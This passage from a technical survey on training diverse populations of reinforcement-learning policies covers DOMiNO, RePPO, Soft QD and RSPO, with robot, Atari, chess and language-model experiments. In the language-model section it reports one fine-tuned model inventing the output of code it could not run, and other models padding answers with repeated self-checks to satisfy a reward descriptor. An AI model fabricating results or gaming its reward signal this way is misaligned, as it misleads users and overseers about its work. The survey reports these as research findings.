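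| Distance to nearest policy | Diversity score | Reward factor | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.875 | Moves away from its neighbour |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 | Attends only to the task |
| 3 | −1.575 | −2.375 | Moves towards its neighbour |

Zahavy and colleagues named this the Van der Waals force, after the forces that hold atoms in a crystal at regular distances. When the factor is multiplied by the distance, the pull at a distance of 3 is about eight times as strong as the push at a distance of 1. The exact powers in the formula seem to matter little, since several other combinations reached about the same return and diversity, though some more slowly.

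DOMiNO's attraction depends only on the distance to the nearest policy, whereas ARAC's depends on how good the other policy is. A DOMiNO population can therefore spread out widely as long as each member has one neighbour at about the right distance.

A preferred distance doesn't guarantee a meaningful change in behaviour. In the room, two agents that use opposite exits are 3 apart, so a target of 2 rewards them for becoming more alike. They can meet the target without changing exits if each waits in the centre for two steps before leaving, which moves their averages to −1 and 1.

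Robotics researchers have reused the formula. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023) combines it with several constraints. *Dual-Force* (2025) applies it to learning from recorded data and adds a constraint that keeps the policies close to demonstrated behaviour.

### A floor under every policy's return

DOMiNO treats good performance as a condition that each policy has to meet:

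$$\max\ \text{Diversity}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} r_e(s,a)\,d_{\pi_i}(s,a) \ge \alpha\,v^*,$$

where $r_e$ is the task reward, $v^*$ is the best achievable value and $\alpha$ is a fraction such as 0.9. Nobody knows $v^*$ in advance. DOMiNO therefore trains one policy on the task reward alone and uses that policy's current score as the estimate.

Each of the other policies has its own Lagrange multiplier $\mu_i$, an adjustable number that sets how much weight the task gets. The policy's total reward is

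$$\sigma(\mu_i)\,r_e + (1-\sigma(\mu_i))\,r_d,$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the multiplier into the range from 0 to 1. The two rewards start with equal weight. If the task-only policy scores 1,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, a policy that scores 850 is below the floor, so its weight on the task rises. At 950 the weight falls and diversity counts for more.

A weight that keeps adjusting can hold a policy near a minimum score in cases where a fixed weight cannot. Suppose a policy can choose between an ordinary routine that scores 1,000 but adds no diversity and an unusual one that scores 500. It could meet a floor of 900 by using the ordinary routine 80 per cent of the time. With a fixed weight, however, one routine nearly always has the higher total, and the policy will use it all the time. At the single weight where the totals are equal, every mixture is equally good, so nothing steers the policy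 towards 900. This may partly explain why fixed weights failed to balance score and diversity on the simulated walker. Hedayatian and colleagues set no such floor and instead make the strength of the repulsion depend on the policies' quality.

A fraction of the best return can be a misleading standard, because it depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the minimum return for the humanoid in the DvD experiments would be about 4,900, so a policy that earned 5,000 points by standing still would count as nearly optimal at running. If the best possible return is negative, no policy can meet the standard. For example, 90 per cent of −100 is −90, which is higher than the best possible return.

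All the policies share one neural network, so they can learn common skills, such as keeping balance, only once. At the start of each run, the program picks a random number from 1 to $n$ and feeds it to the network along with the observations. This number determines which policy acts. The network estimates future task reward and future diversity reward separately, because the two can differ greatly in scale. The program also keeps running averages of each policy's features and rewards, which it uses to compute the distances and check the floor.

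### Ten ways to stand

Zahavy and colleagues ran most of their experiments in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with standard tasks. In the standing task for a two-legged walker, the reward is mainly for height. With ten policies and a floor of 90 per cent, the walker learned to stand on both legs, to balance on either leg with the other lifted forward or backward, to spread its legs, and to stamp. Other policies learned different ways of walking. The method also produced varied ways of standing and walking for a simulated dog, a much harder body with 38 controls and 223 numbers in each observation.

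The two settings worked roughly as intended. Policies met the floor at every population size tested. When the researchers varied $\alpha$ and $\ell_0$ together, the results formed a grid because $\alpha$ determined the return and $\ell_0$ the distance. The Van der Waals reward also worked without a floor, and policies with a preferred distance of 0.25 ended up about 0.25 apart. At large preferred distances, though, only small populations could reach the target without losing performance, presumably because the space of good solutions is limited.

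Lowering the performance floor usually produced more variety. On the walking task, however, policies allowed to perform at half the best level were sometimes no more varied than those required to reach 90 per cent of it. The researchers suggest that DOMiNO tends to find policies just above the floor, and that a walker performing at half the best level is less stable, so it has fewer ways to walk.

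The DOMiNO paper also tests SMERL, a 2020 method that adds a diversity reward only while a policy performs well enough. After tuning, SMERL matched some of DOMiNO's best results with ten policies, but the diversity weight that worked for ten produced no diversity at any other population size. All these comparisons used DOMiNO's repulsive reward, so they test how to balance diversity against the task. They don't show whether this reward finds more varied behaviour than another measure would.

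### Altered bodies and altered ground

A better test of whether the differences matter is to change the environment after training and see whether at least one policy still performs well. Zahavy and colleagues altered the walker's body or its physics, and in one test they repeatedly disabled two joints for short periods. They ran each of the ten policies ten times in the altered environment, picked the best policy, and ran it 40 more times. They compared its average reward with that of a single policy trained in the ordinary way.

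With small changes, DOMiNO's chosen policy and the ordinary one performed about equally well. As the changes grew, DOMiNO's policy earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward, although in some tests all the methods did about equally well. About 30 trial runs, shared among the ten policies, were enough to find one that beat the ordinary policy.

Picking the best of ten policies is an advantage in itself, so the researchers also tried ten policies without any diversity reward. These did about as well as one policy, apparently because all ten had learned the same behaviour. This is good evidence that the gain came from diversity and not just from more attempts. However, the ten policies seem to have shared a network, which would make them more likely to be alike. The experiments don't include the harder baseline of ten networks trained separately from different seeds.

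The comparison with SMERL also depends on tuning. SMERL adapted less well than DOMiNO with the weight that looked best on the original task, but about as well with a weight twice as large. DOMiNO's advantage here is that it has no such weight to choose.

In a separate test, the researchers trained a two-legged walker on flat ground, then rescaled its leg segments by up to 35 per cent or put obstacles in its way. Performance fell less steeply with diverse policies when the legs changed. Diversity also helped with stumps and pits, though performance still dropped sharply. It made little difference on stairs.

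### Chess players with different blind spots

Chess provides a test that doesn't rely on DOMiNO's distance measure. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) applied the Van der Waals reward to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns chess by playing against itself. They trained ten players in one network, including one, player 0, that trained only to win. Each player's expected features recorded where its pieces tended to be.

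Most of the players pushed their central pawns, while one preferred to develop a bishop from the side. Across 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves when each searched as deeply as in training. With 250 times as much search, the average fell to 1.65. The researchers suggest that very strong play may leave less room for difference, or that the diversity may have become specific to the search depth used in training. In either case, how varied a population looks can depend on the test conditions.

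The differences also affected which problems the players could solve. When a puzzle counted as solved if any of the ten players found the answer, the team solved about 2.5 to 16 per cent more puzzles than player 0, depending on the puzzle set. To check whether extra attempts alone explained this, the researchers let player 0 try repeatedly with different random seeds in its search. The varied team did better at every team size. In matches, player 0 was the strongest player overall but not the best in any particular opening. When a selection rule chose the player for each opening, the team was 50 Elo points stronger than the ordinary AlphaZero, equivalent to a score of 57 per cent, while player 0 alone was 30 points stronger.

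For a tester, this is more useful evidence than a set of unusual gaits, because it shows that repelled copies of a capable system can fail on different problems. But it doesn't establish how repulsion compares with independent training. Separately trained copies of ordinary AlphaZero also solved more puzzles together than one copy did. Three diverse teams solved considerably more than three ordinary copies, but each team had five players, so 15 players were compared with three. Training a team took no more computing time than training a single player, which favours the diverse team if computing time is the limit.

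### When repulsion stays near one solution

The 2021 proof doesn't cover any of these diversity rewards. Imitation minimises a squared distance, which is convex and has a single lowest value. DOMiNO maximises the distance, which can leave a policy stuck at a poor solution. Suppose one agent in the room has a fixed average position of 0.5, while another is at 0.6 and still learning. Repulsion pushes the second agent right, towards 1.5, where it will be 1 away from the first. At −1.5 it would be 2 away, but to get there it would first have to move closer to the first agent. Zahavy and colleagues show that for non-convex goals their procedure still gives upper and lower limits on the best possible score, but they don't show that it reaches that score, so the case for DOMiNO rests on experiments.

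Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, found this kind of trap in tasks for a robot arm. In one, five policies had to learn to press a button and could use different parts of the arm. DOMiNO often produced five policies that all used the same part, though which part varied between training runs. Five separate runs might therefore have found more ways to press the button than five policies trained to differ, but would have taken about five times as much training. In a maze, most policies took safe routes around the obstacles and left the other paths unexplored.

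Braun and colleagues blame the way the agents explore, not the diversity objective. An agent that changes its actions a little at a time seldom gets from one way of touching an object to another, because the movements in between fail or cause collisions. When the researchers increased the penalty for collisions, DOMiNO's policies stopped touching the object at all. They therefore search over whole movements first, keep a varied set of good ones, and use these to start DOMiNO's training. This produced 1.5 times the diversity of the best alternative, with similar task performance. The diversity reward was still necessary, because policies trained on the varied movements without it became alike again.

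They also found that DOMiNO is sensitive to its estimate of the best achievable value. If the estimate rises too fast, the floor rises with it and suppresses diversity before the policies have time to separate. Using the highest value any policy has reached so far gives a steadier target, and this improved ordinary DOMiNO too.

Leon, Riccio and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX*, raise a related objection to the floor itself. An unfamiliar strategy often performs badly until the agent has practised it, so a strict floor can force a policy back to the usual solution too early. They found Lagrange multipliers unsatisfactory in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Their system, DUPLEX, keeps DOMiNO's repulsive reward but scales it to the task reward and reduces it smoothly as performance falls. In their tests, only DUPLEX learned driving styles that were both varied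 and competitive.

Zahavy and colleagues did not aim to show that DOMiNO beats earlier methods, and other researchers' comparisons are mixed. In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024) tested DOMiNO against their own method, QDAC, on changed bodies and environments. DOMiNO did slightly better than the stronger version of QDAC when gravity changed, but that version jumped higher hurdles than any other method. QDAC also lets a user ask for a particular behaviour, such as keeping one foot on the ground 10 per cent of the time, whereas DOMiNO returns a fixed set of policies that someone has to watch to learn what they do.

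Testers may also find the settings hard to use. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) wanted a tool for ice hockey game testers at Electronic Arts who had no training in reinforcement learning. They decided against DOMiNO because it was reported to be unstable and because a fraction of the maximum reward is hard to interpret. Instead, they trained agents one after another and required shots of the same type to come from places at least two metres apart, a distance that a tester can judge by looking at the rink.

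## Repulsion inside PPO, from walking robots to language models

Fuchs and colleagues had to decide in advance that shots should differ in where they come from. Quality-diversity methods start from a behaviour descriptor, a short list of measurements chosen to summarise how a policy behaves, and look for many good solutions that differ on those measurements. Repulsive Population Policy Optimization (RePPO), which Hedayatian and colleagues published in October 2026, does this by adding repulsion to PPO. They tested it on simulated robots, video games and language models.

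### One policy per cell

Most quality-diversity methods keep an archive. For a two-legged robot, the descriptor is often the share of time that each foot touches the ground. These two shares can form the axes of a square chart divided into 2,500 cells. MAP-Elites, one of the original algorithms, makes random changes to copies of stored policies, runs each copy and finds its cell. The copy goes into the archive if the cell is empty or holds a worse policy. The usual measure of success, the QD Score, adds up the quality of the best policy in every occupied cell.

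Random changes work poorly on large neural networks, so later methods add reinforcement learning. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) introduced PPGA in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*. PPGA uses PPO to estimate which changes to a policy's weights would raise its return or the contact time of each foot. It then mixes these changes in various proportions to create new policies, places them in the archive, and continues the search in the direction that improved the archive most. A foot's share of contact time describes a whole run, but PPO needs a reward at each step, so Batra and colleagues rewarded the policy on every step when the foot was on the ground. One gait they found was a fast jump in which the humanoid's left foot touched the ground 30 per cent of the time and its right foot 22 per cent.

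The more recent DCRL-ME combines random changes with policy gradients. It also trains a single network to match the descriptor it receives as input, and adds specialised copies of that network to the archive.

Archives become unwieldy as the descriptor gets longer. Fifty divisions per foot make 2,500 cells for a two-legged robot and 6.25 million for a four-legged one. When Hedayatian and colleagues ran PPGA on a four-legged robot, they used only ten divisions per foot, which still makes 10,000 cells. Some archives fix the number of cells instead, but then each cell covers a larger region as the descriptor gets longer. If every cell holds a large network, even a modest archive takes a lot of compute to train and a lot of space to store.

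### A score without cells

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, replaced the cells with a smooth score. They compare each solution to a lamp placed at its descriptor, with a brightness equal to its quality $f_n$. The brightness at any point $\mathbf{b}$ in the space of behaviours comes from whichever lamp lights it best:

$$v(\mathbf{b}) = \max_n\, f_n \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{b}-\mathbf{b}_n\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

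The Soft QD Score is the total brightness over the whole space. A better solution lights its surroundings more strongly, but two solutions close together add little more light than one.

This total is hard to compute, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis derived a simpler lower bound. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

$$S = \sum_{n} f_n - \sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{b}_i-\mathbf{b}_j\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

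The first sum adds up the qualities, and the second subtracts an overlap for each pair of solutions. The scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two solutions must be before they stop overlapping. Two policies of quality 1 together score 2 when they behave very differently and 1 when they behave identically. The penalty for overlap is largest when both policies are good. Two identical policies of quality 4 lose 4 points, but if one has quality 1, they lose only 2. A weak policy can therefore improve at the task before the pressure to differ becomes strong.

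In tests on a mathematical problem, the best archive methods did slightly better than the new method when the descriptor had four numbers. The new method did better with eight and sixteen, although its lead over the strongest archive method was not statistically significant on one of the two measures. It needed the derivatives of each solution's quality and descriptor, which are usually unavailable when a policy acts in an environment.

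### How hard two policies push

RePPO avoids this requirement in the same way as DOMiNO, by turning the derivative of the diversity score into a reward. This works for any descriptor that adds up step by step. Let $\mathbf{m}(s,a)$ be the list of signals at one step, such as +1 for a foot on the ground and −1 for a foot in the air. Policy $k$ then receives

$$\tilde r_k(s,a) = W_k\, r(s,a) + \mathbf{c}_k\cdot\mathbf{m}(s,a),$$

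with

$$W_k = 1-\frac12\sum_{i\ne k}\sqrt{\frac{f_i}{f_k}}\;e^{-\lVert \mathbf{b}_k-\mathbf{b}_i\rVert^2/\ell^2},\qquad
\mathbf{c}_k=\sum_{i\neq k}\frac{2\sqrt{f_kf_i}}{\ell^2}\;e^{-\lVert \mathbf{b}_k-\mathbf{b}_i\rVert^2/\ell^2}\,(\mathbf{b}_k-\mathbf{b}_i).$$

The number $W_k$ is how much the score rises when policy $k$'s return improves slightly. The vector $\mathbf{c}_k$ gives the direction in which the policy should change its behaviour. If the policy keeps its left foot on the ground more than a similar policy does, the left-foot entry of $\mathbf{c}_k$ is positive, and the policy gets a small extra reward at every timestep when that foot is down.

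For two policies of quality 1, with a single descriptor and a scale of 1, the length of $\mathbf{c}_k$ is $2d\,e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the policies.

| Distance | Overlap | Weight on the task, $W_k$ | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

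The repulsion between identical policies is zero, so they start to separate only after a chance difference arises, as in DOMiNO. The repulsion is strongest at a distance of about 0.71 and is almost zero by 2.

Unlike the second version of DOMiNO, RePPO has no attraction between policies. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis use "attractive forces" to mean the pull towards higher quality. Repulsion in RePPO fades by itself as policies separate, so once a policy is unusual, its training can focus on the task. The drawback is that a weak policy doesn't benefit from a strong one, because each learns only from its own runs.

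### When improvement lowers the score

The formula for $W_k$ has a serious flaw: it can make the weight on the task negative, so that a policy earns more by getting worse at the task. If several equally good policies behave identically, each neighbour subtracts 0.5, so the weight is 0.5 with two such policies, zero with three and −0.5 with four. Even with only two policies, $W_k$ is negative for a policy that behaves exactly like one more than four times as good.

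The problem comes from the lower bound, not the idea behind it. Four identical policies of quality 1 light the space only as well as one, so their true score is 1 in these units. The formula for $S$ starts with 4 and subtracts 1 for each of the six pairs, which gives −2. The full calculation would also add back the four overlaps among groups of three and subtract the one overlap among all four, giving 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis proved that the true score never falls when a policy improves without changing its behaviour. They also showed that the error from ignoring larger groups shrinks as solutions spread out, but policies trained with PPO often start close together.

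Hedayatian and colleagues tried the exact $W_k$ on a simulated humanoid, and training collapsed in all three runs. The best policy averaged a return of 282, compared with 8,336 when they fixed $W_k$ at 1. Once a policy had learned a bad behaviour, such as immediately falling over, PPO couldn't recover from it. RePPO therefore fixes the task weight at 1, so it no longer follows the gradient of the Soft QD bound, and the support for it comes from experiments instead of the derivation.

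### Making it work with PPO

RePPO also keeps moving averages of each policy's return and descriptor, so that a few odd runs don't change the direction of the push. It subtracts the lowest return in the population from all the returns and adds a small constant, because the formulas need positive quality values. It stretches the descriptor scale near its ends, so the difference between 1 and 2 per cent ground contact counts for more than that between 50 and 51 per cent. Only a policy's nearest neighbours, usually eight, push it.

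Each policy also has two critics, one that predicts future task reward and one that predicts the future behaviour signals. The weights in $\mathbf{c}_k$ change as the population changes, and a single critic trained on the combined reward would have to keep relearning its predictions. With two critics, the signals stay the same and only the way RePPO combines them changes:

$$\tilde A = \bar A^{\,r} + \sum_j p_j\,\bar A^{\,m_j}.$$

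Here $\bar A^{\,r}$ is the advantage for the task and $\bar A^{\,m_j}$ is the advantage for behaviour signal $j$, each rescaled to a comparable size. RePPO gets the weights $p_j$ by converting $\mathbf{c}_k$ back from the stretched scale and capping its length, at 1 in the main robot experiments.

This cap seems to matter more than the curve in the table above. Returns on the humanoid run into the thousands, and $\mathbf{c}_k$ grows with them. Suppose two policies each have a quality of 2,000 after the subtraction. With the scale used for the humanoid, the push given by the formula reaches the cap almost as soon as the policies differ, and is still above it when one has a foot on the ground 50 per cent of the time and the other 73 per cent. In such cases the cap sets the strength of the push, so the formula affects only its direction.

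### Counting distinct behaviours

Hedayatian and colleagues measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The score starts from a table of similarities between every pair of items, as DvD's determinant does, and divides it by the number of items, $n$. If the resulting matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\!\left(-\sum_{i}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right).$$

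The survey *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes the Vendi Score as the effective number of unique items. It is 1 when all items are identical and $n$ when all are completely dissimilar. Two policies with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as about 1.75 policies. If two of three policies are identical and the third is completely different, the score is 1.89. The determinant for the same three policies would be zero, so the Vendi Score is more useful for describing a population with some duplicates.

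The score still depends on the descriptor and on how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the robot experiments, two policies count as almost unrelated only if a foot is always on the ground in one and never in the other, or if they differ by as much in some other way. 32 policies can't all be that different from one another, so a population of 32 could never score close to 32.

### Thirty-two robots

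The first experiments used four simulated robots: a four-legged Ant, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, a Humanoid, and a two-legged Walker2D. Hedayatian and colleagues used RePPO to train 32 policies for each robot, with foot contact as the descriptor. For comparison, they trained 32 independent policies with the same program and the repulsion switched off, and ran four archive methods. Each method used about 2.05 billion steps of experience in total, except PPGA, which used 2.74 billion.

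Before measuring diversity, they discarded every policy that scored below 10 per cent of the best score on the task, or 25 per cent for the Ant. They chose the higher limit after seeing that many of the Ant policies in the archives stood almost still. These policies filled different cells by holding different legs in the air, and they collected enough reward for staying upright to pass the lower limit.

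| Robot | Mean return: RePPO | Independent | DCRL-ME | Vendi Score: RePPO | Independent | DCRL-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,011 | 3,683 | 1,174 | 1.82 | 1.10 | 2.69 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,419 | 9,125 | 4,471 | 6.02 | 1.04 | 5.55 |
| Humanoid | 6,130 | 6,744 | 4,263 | 6.38 | 1.28 | 3.27 |
| Walker2D | 4,035 | 6,191 | 3,214 | 4.59 | 1.15 | 5.21 |

Independent training produced almost no variety by this measure. On HalfCheetah, all 32 policies passed the filter, but together they counted as 1.04 behaviours. DCRL-ME came closest to matching RePPO. It produced more variety than RePPO on two of the robots, but its policies were usually weaker.

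Repulsion had little effect on the best policy in a population. RePPO's best HalfCheetah policy scored 9,536, against 10,185 for independent training, and its best Walker2D policy scored slightly higher than the best independent one. The highest-scoring Humanoid policy came from PPGA, with 9,907 against 8,190 for RePPO's best.

Average performance fell much more. RePPO's HalfCheetah policies scored less than half as much on average as the independent ones, because many of the unusual gaits were slow. Hedayatian and colleagues combine quality and diversity by multiplying the mean return by the Vendi Score, a method adapted from *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024). RePPO came first on all four robots by this measure. On HalfCheetah it scored 26,571, against 9,454 for independent training, so six behaviours at half speed count as almost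 three times as good as one at full speed. That may suit someone exploring what a robot can do, but it is too generous for stress-testing, which needs competent copies. Most of these HalfCheetah policies would probably miss the 90 per cent floor that Zahavy and colleagues used.

The comparison with independent training is also somewhat circular, because RePPO rewards differences in foot contact, which the Vendi Score then measures. Pictures of the gaits do show the robots carrying their weight on different feet. But unlike Zahavy and colleagues, Hedayatian and colleagues didn't change the robots' bodies or surroundings after training, so we can't tell from these results whether one gait would still work where another failed.

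### What the settings change

On the humanoid, raising the cap on repulsion from 0.1 to 1 increased the Vendi Score from 3.92 to 6.33 with little change in mean return. Raising it to 8 added only a little more variety, and the mean return fell from 6,200 to 4,691.

RePPO has no preferred distance, but the scale $\ell$ plays a similar role. At a small scale, the humanoids were fast but close together on the chart. At much larger scales, they crowded into its corners and left the middle empty. This happens with many kinds of repulsion, because the corners are furthest from the other humanoids.

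The researchers also tried letting only better policies repel worse ones. This made almost no difference to the best policy, but it left the rest of the population weaker and less varied. Changing the number of neighbours from eight to four or sixteen had little effect.

Population size mattered more. With total training fixed, the Vendi Score rose from 3.76 for eight policies to 6.97 for 64, but a population of 64 had a lower mean return than one of 32 because each policy got half as much experience. Someone who wants more varied policies therefore has to do more training or accept less competent ones.

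### A strategy that independent training missed

The next experiments used four Atari games, with policies that learned directly from the screen. Each population had eight policies, each trained for 10 million steps. The archive method here was RefQD, which saves memory by sharing most of the network across its 1,000 cells.

The clearest result came from Seaquest, in which the player controls a submarine. The descriptor recorded the submarine's depth and horizontal position. In all five runs, every independently trained policy patrolled near the sea floor. Repulsion pushed some of RePPO's policies into shallower water. In four of the five runs, RePPO's best policy operated just below the surface and outscored every independent policy. The best score in a population averaged 3,382 with repulsion and 1,907 without.

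This is better evidence than the robot results, because the difference showed up in the game's own score. However, the researchers had included depth in the descriptor, and depth happened to separate the ordinary strategy from the better one. If they had recorded only horizontal position, repulsion might have spread the submarines along the sea floor.

In the other three games, RePPO's populations were more varied than the independent ones, but their best scores were about the same. In Asterix and Ms. Pac-Man, different independent training runs already favoured different sides of the screen, left or right, which are about equally rewarding, like the two exits in the room. RePPO added variety between top and bottom. RefQD's policies in Ms. Pac-Man were slightly more varied than RePPO's, with a Vendi Score of 3.65 against 3.38, but their mean score was 474 against 2,088.

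A smaller experiment used LunarLander, a task that favours one behaviour because it rewards a gentle, fuel-efficient landing near a pad. The descriptor recorded where and how fast the craft first touched the ground. Repulsion roughly doubled the Vendi Score, from 1.05 to 2.06, but the mean return fell from 272 to 185. The policies differed mainly in where they landed and much less in how fast.

### Five language models with different styles

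*Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (2024) had already applied quality-diversity to language models, but it used evolutionary search, merging and mutating fine-tuned models to create new ones. Hedayatian and colleagues say they were the first to fine-tune language models with quality-diversity reinforcement learning.

They used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and IBM's Granite-4.1-3B. To avoid storing five full copies of a model, they made each member of a population a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared, frozen model. Each member trained on the same mathematics problems and earned a reward for a correct final answer.

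The descriptor had four parts: how much of a solution was Python code, how often it explicitly checked its own work, how much mathematical notation it used, and how much it used lists and headings. An incorrect solution counted as zero on all four, so writing wrong answers in an unusual style couldn't make a member look different.

Hedayatian and colleagues compared the result with five independently trained adapters and with the original model prompted to write in five different styles. Each member attempted each of the 1,447 test problems eight times. They also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to identify which member had written a solution. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

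| Model and population | Accuracy per attempt | Vendi Score | Author identified | Problems solved at least once in 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 32.0% | – | – | 69.4% |
| Qwen3, prompted styles | 27.4% | 1.11 | 51% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3, independent | 42.3% | 1.04 | 41% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 82% | 71.5% |
| Granite, original | 23.3% | – | – | 70.4% |
| Granite, prompted styles | 16.3% | 1.01 | 31% | 68.1% |
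| Granite, independent | 56.0% | 1.03 | 53% | 79.3% |
| Granite, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 81% | 79.1% |

Repulsion gave the members recognisably different styles and lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point. Prompting for different styles produced much less variety and reduced accuracy more. Training a population with repulsion took about 100 GPU-hours for Qwen3 and 320 for Granite, about the same as independent training.

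But the last column shows that the varied population solved no more problems than the independent one. The same is true with only one attempt per member, where the Qwen3 populations solved 58.8 per cent with repulsion and 58.9 per cent without. If the members had learned different ways of reasoning, at least some would probably have solved problems that others failed, raising the population's joint accuracy.

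The solutions themselves support this. When asked how many ways eight people can sit in a row if two insist on sitting together, all five Qwen3 members treated the pair as one unit. One set out the steps in a numbered list, another wrote plain prose, and a third added Python code at the end. On a problem about the area of a triangle, four members used Heron's formula, which needs only the side lengths, while the fifth worked out the height. This hints at a real difference in method, but it is a single example and could easily be chance.

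Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were mostly in presentation, and attribute this to their hand-designed descriptors. RePPO produced the behaviour that these descriptors rewarded. One Qwen3 member included Python code in 92 per cent of its solutions, nearly always after it had already solved the problem in prose. It could not run the code, so it made up the output, which matched what the code would have printed only about half the time. Some Granite solutions repeated the same check many times, because the descriptor counted checks whether or not they were useful.

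The invented output is an interesting fault for someone testing AI systems, but repulsion helped to create it. The reward for containing code made that member write programs it couldn't run. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinarily trained Qwen3 often invents output, and a tester who trains varied copies would have to check which faults come from the diversity reward.

### Rewarding the team's answers

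A different approach leaves out descriptors and rewards the population for solving more problems together. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, trained five adapters jointly and took one answer from each. If $m$ of the five answers to a problem are correct, the program picks one correct answer at random and gives it an advantage of

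$$1-\frac{m}{5}.$$

The other four answers get no reward. A policy that is the only one to solve a problem therefore gets 0.8. If four policies solve it, the one picked gets 0.2, and if all five do, none gets any reward. Each policy learns most from succeeding where the others fail, so training encourages the policies to specialise even though no part of the reward measures how much they differ.

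This improved joint accuracy. On Sudoku puzzles, the five policies together solved 80.3 per cent, while a single policy given five attempts solved 74.2 per cent. Making the single policy's adapter five times as large didn't help. Five independently trained policies with the same total computing budget also did worse than the jointly trained ones. When each policy gave its most likely answer, all five were correct on only 6 per cent of the examples, and exactly one was correct on 44 per cent. But joint training made the individual policies less accurate on most of the tasks tested.

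These results aren't directly comparable with RePPO's, because the models and problems differed. Mahajan and colleagues' policies overlapped much more on school mathematics problems, which are closer to those Hedayatian and colleagues used, although joint accuracy still improved. Even so, the contrast suggests that a reward based on outcomes can produce more useful differences than a reward based on style, at least when a program can check the answers.

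Other researchers have tried to diversify language models without a hand-made list of stylistic features. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains a single model and multiplies the quality of each answer by its difference from the model's other answers, so a worthless answer gets no reward however unusual it is. *PopuLoRA* (2026) has some adapters write problems for others to solve. The problem-writer gets more reward when the solver paired with it fails more often, but none if no solver succeeds, which discourages impossible problems.

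*UpSkill* (2026) gives a model a numbered skill and rewards it for answers that make the number recognisable. Mahajan and colleagues compared their method with UpSkill on a task its developers had designed, which asks for an arithmetic expression relating three digits. Their five policies did better than UpSkill, and so did a single policy trained to succeed at least once in five attempts.

In the same experiment, three of the five policies mostly used the remainder operation but tended to succeed on different problems. For about a third of all the problems, exactly one of the three found a correct answer using that operation. A descriptor that counted operations would have made the three look like near-duplicates.

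## Strategies learned one after another, and how distance measures mislead

DOMiNO and RePPO train a whole population at once. In 2019, Masood and Doshi-Velez instead trained policies one after another with a method called DIPG. Two later systems, RSPO and SIPO, also do this. RSPO pushes each new policy away from the actions that earlier policies would choose, while SIPO pushes it away from the states they reach. SIPO compares states because policies that looked identical on screen could get almost perfect diversity scores when compared by their actions.

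### Comparing distributions of trajectories

DIPG rewards a new policy for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its trajectories and those of the finished policies. Given a similarity score $k$ for any two trajectories,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from the new policy and $y$ and $y'$ from a finished one. The result is zero when both policies produce the same mix of trajectories. It can therefore distinguish an agent that goes left in half its runs and right in the other half from one that never leaves the centre, which DOMiNO's averages can't do.

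MMD depends heavily on how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the seven-by-three room, the direct-left path is on average 0.5 squares from the detour and 3 squares from the right-going path. If similarity follows a bell curve one square wide, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.24 for the detour and 1.98 for the other exit. These scores seem sensible, but the maximum is 2, so moving the exits fifty squares away would barely raise the score, and a wide detour to the same exit would score almost as high as going to the other exit.

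### Switching the reward

RSPO, or Reward-Switching Policy Optimization, comes from Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*. After each run, it calculates how surprising the agent's actions would have been coming from each finished policy $\pi_j$:

$$\mathrm{NLL}_j(\tau) = -\sum_t \log \pi_j(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Suppose a finished policy steps left with probability 0.9 from any square and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other seven directions. Three steps left have a surprise of 0.32, while three steps right have a surprise of 12.7. With a threshold of 5, only the three steps right count as new.

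The agent's reward at each step is then

$$r_t^{\text{RSPO}} = \varphi(\tau)\,r_t + \lambda\sum_j\big(1-\varphi_j(\tau)\big)\,r^{\text{int}}(s_t,a_t;\pi_j).$$

Here $\varphi_j$ is 1 if the run is surprising enough under policy $j$ and 0 if not, and $\varphi$ is 1 only if $\varphi_j$ is 1 for every finished policy. When $\varphi$ is 1, the run gets only the ordinary task reward. Otherwise it gets no task reward, however well it did the task, and instead gets a novelty reward for moving away from each policy it resembles.

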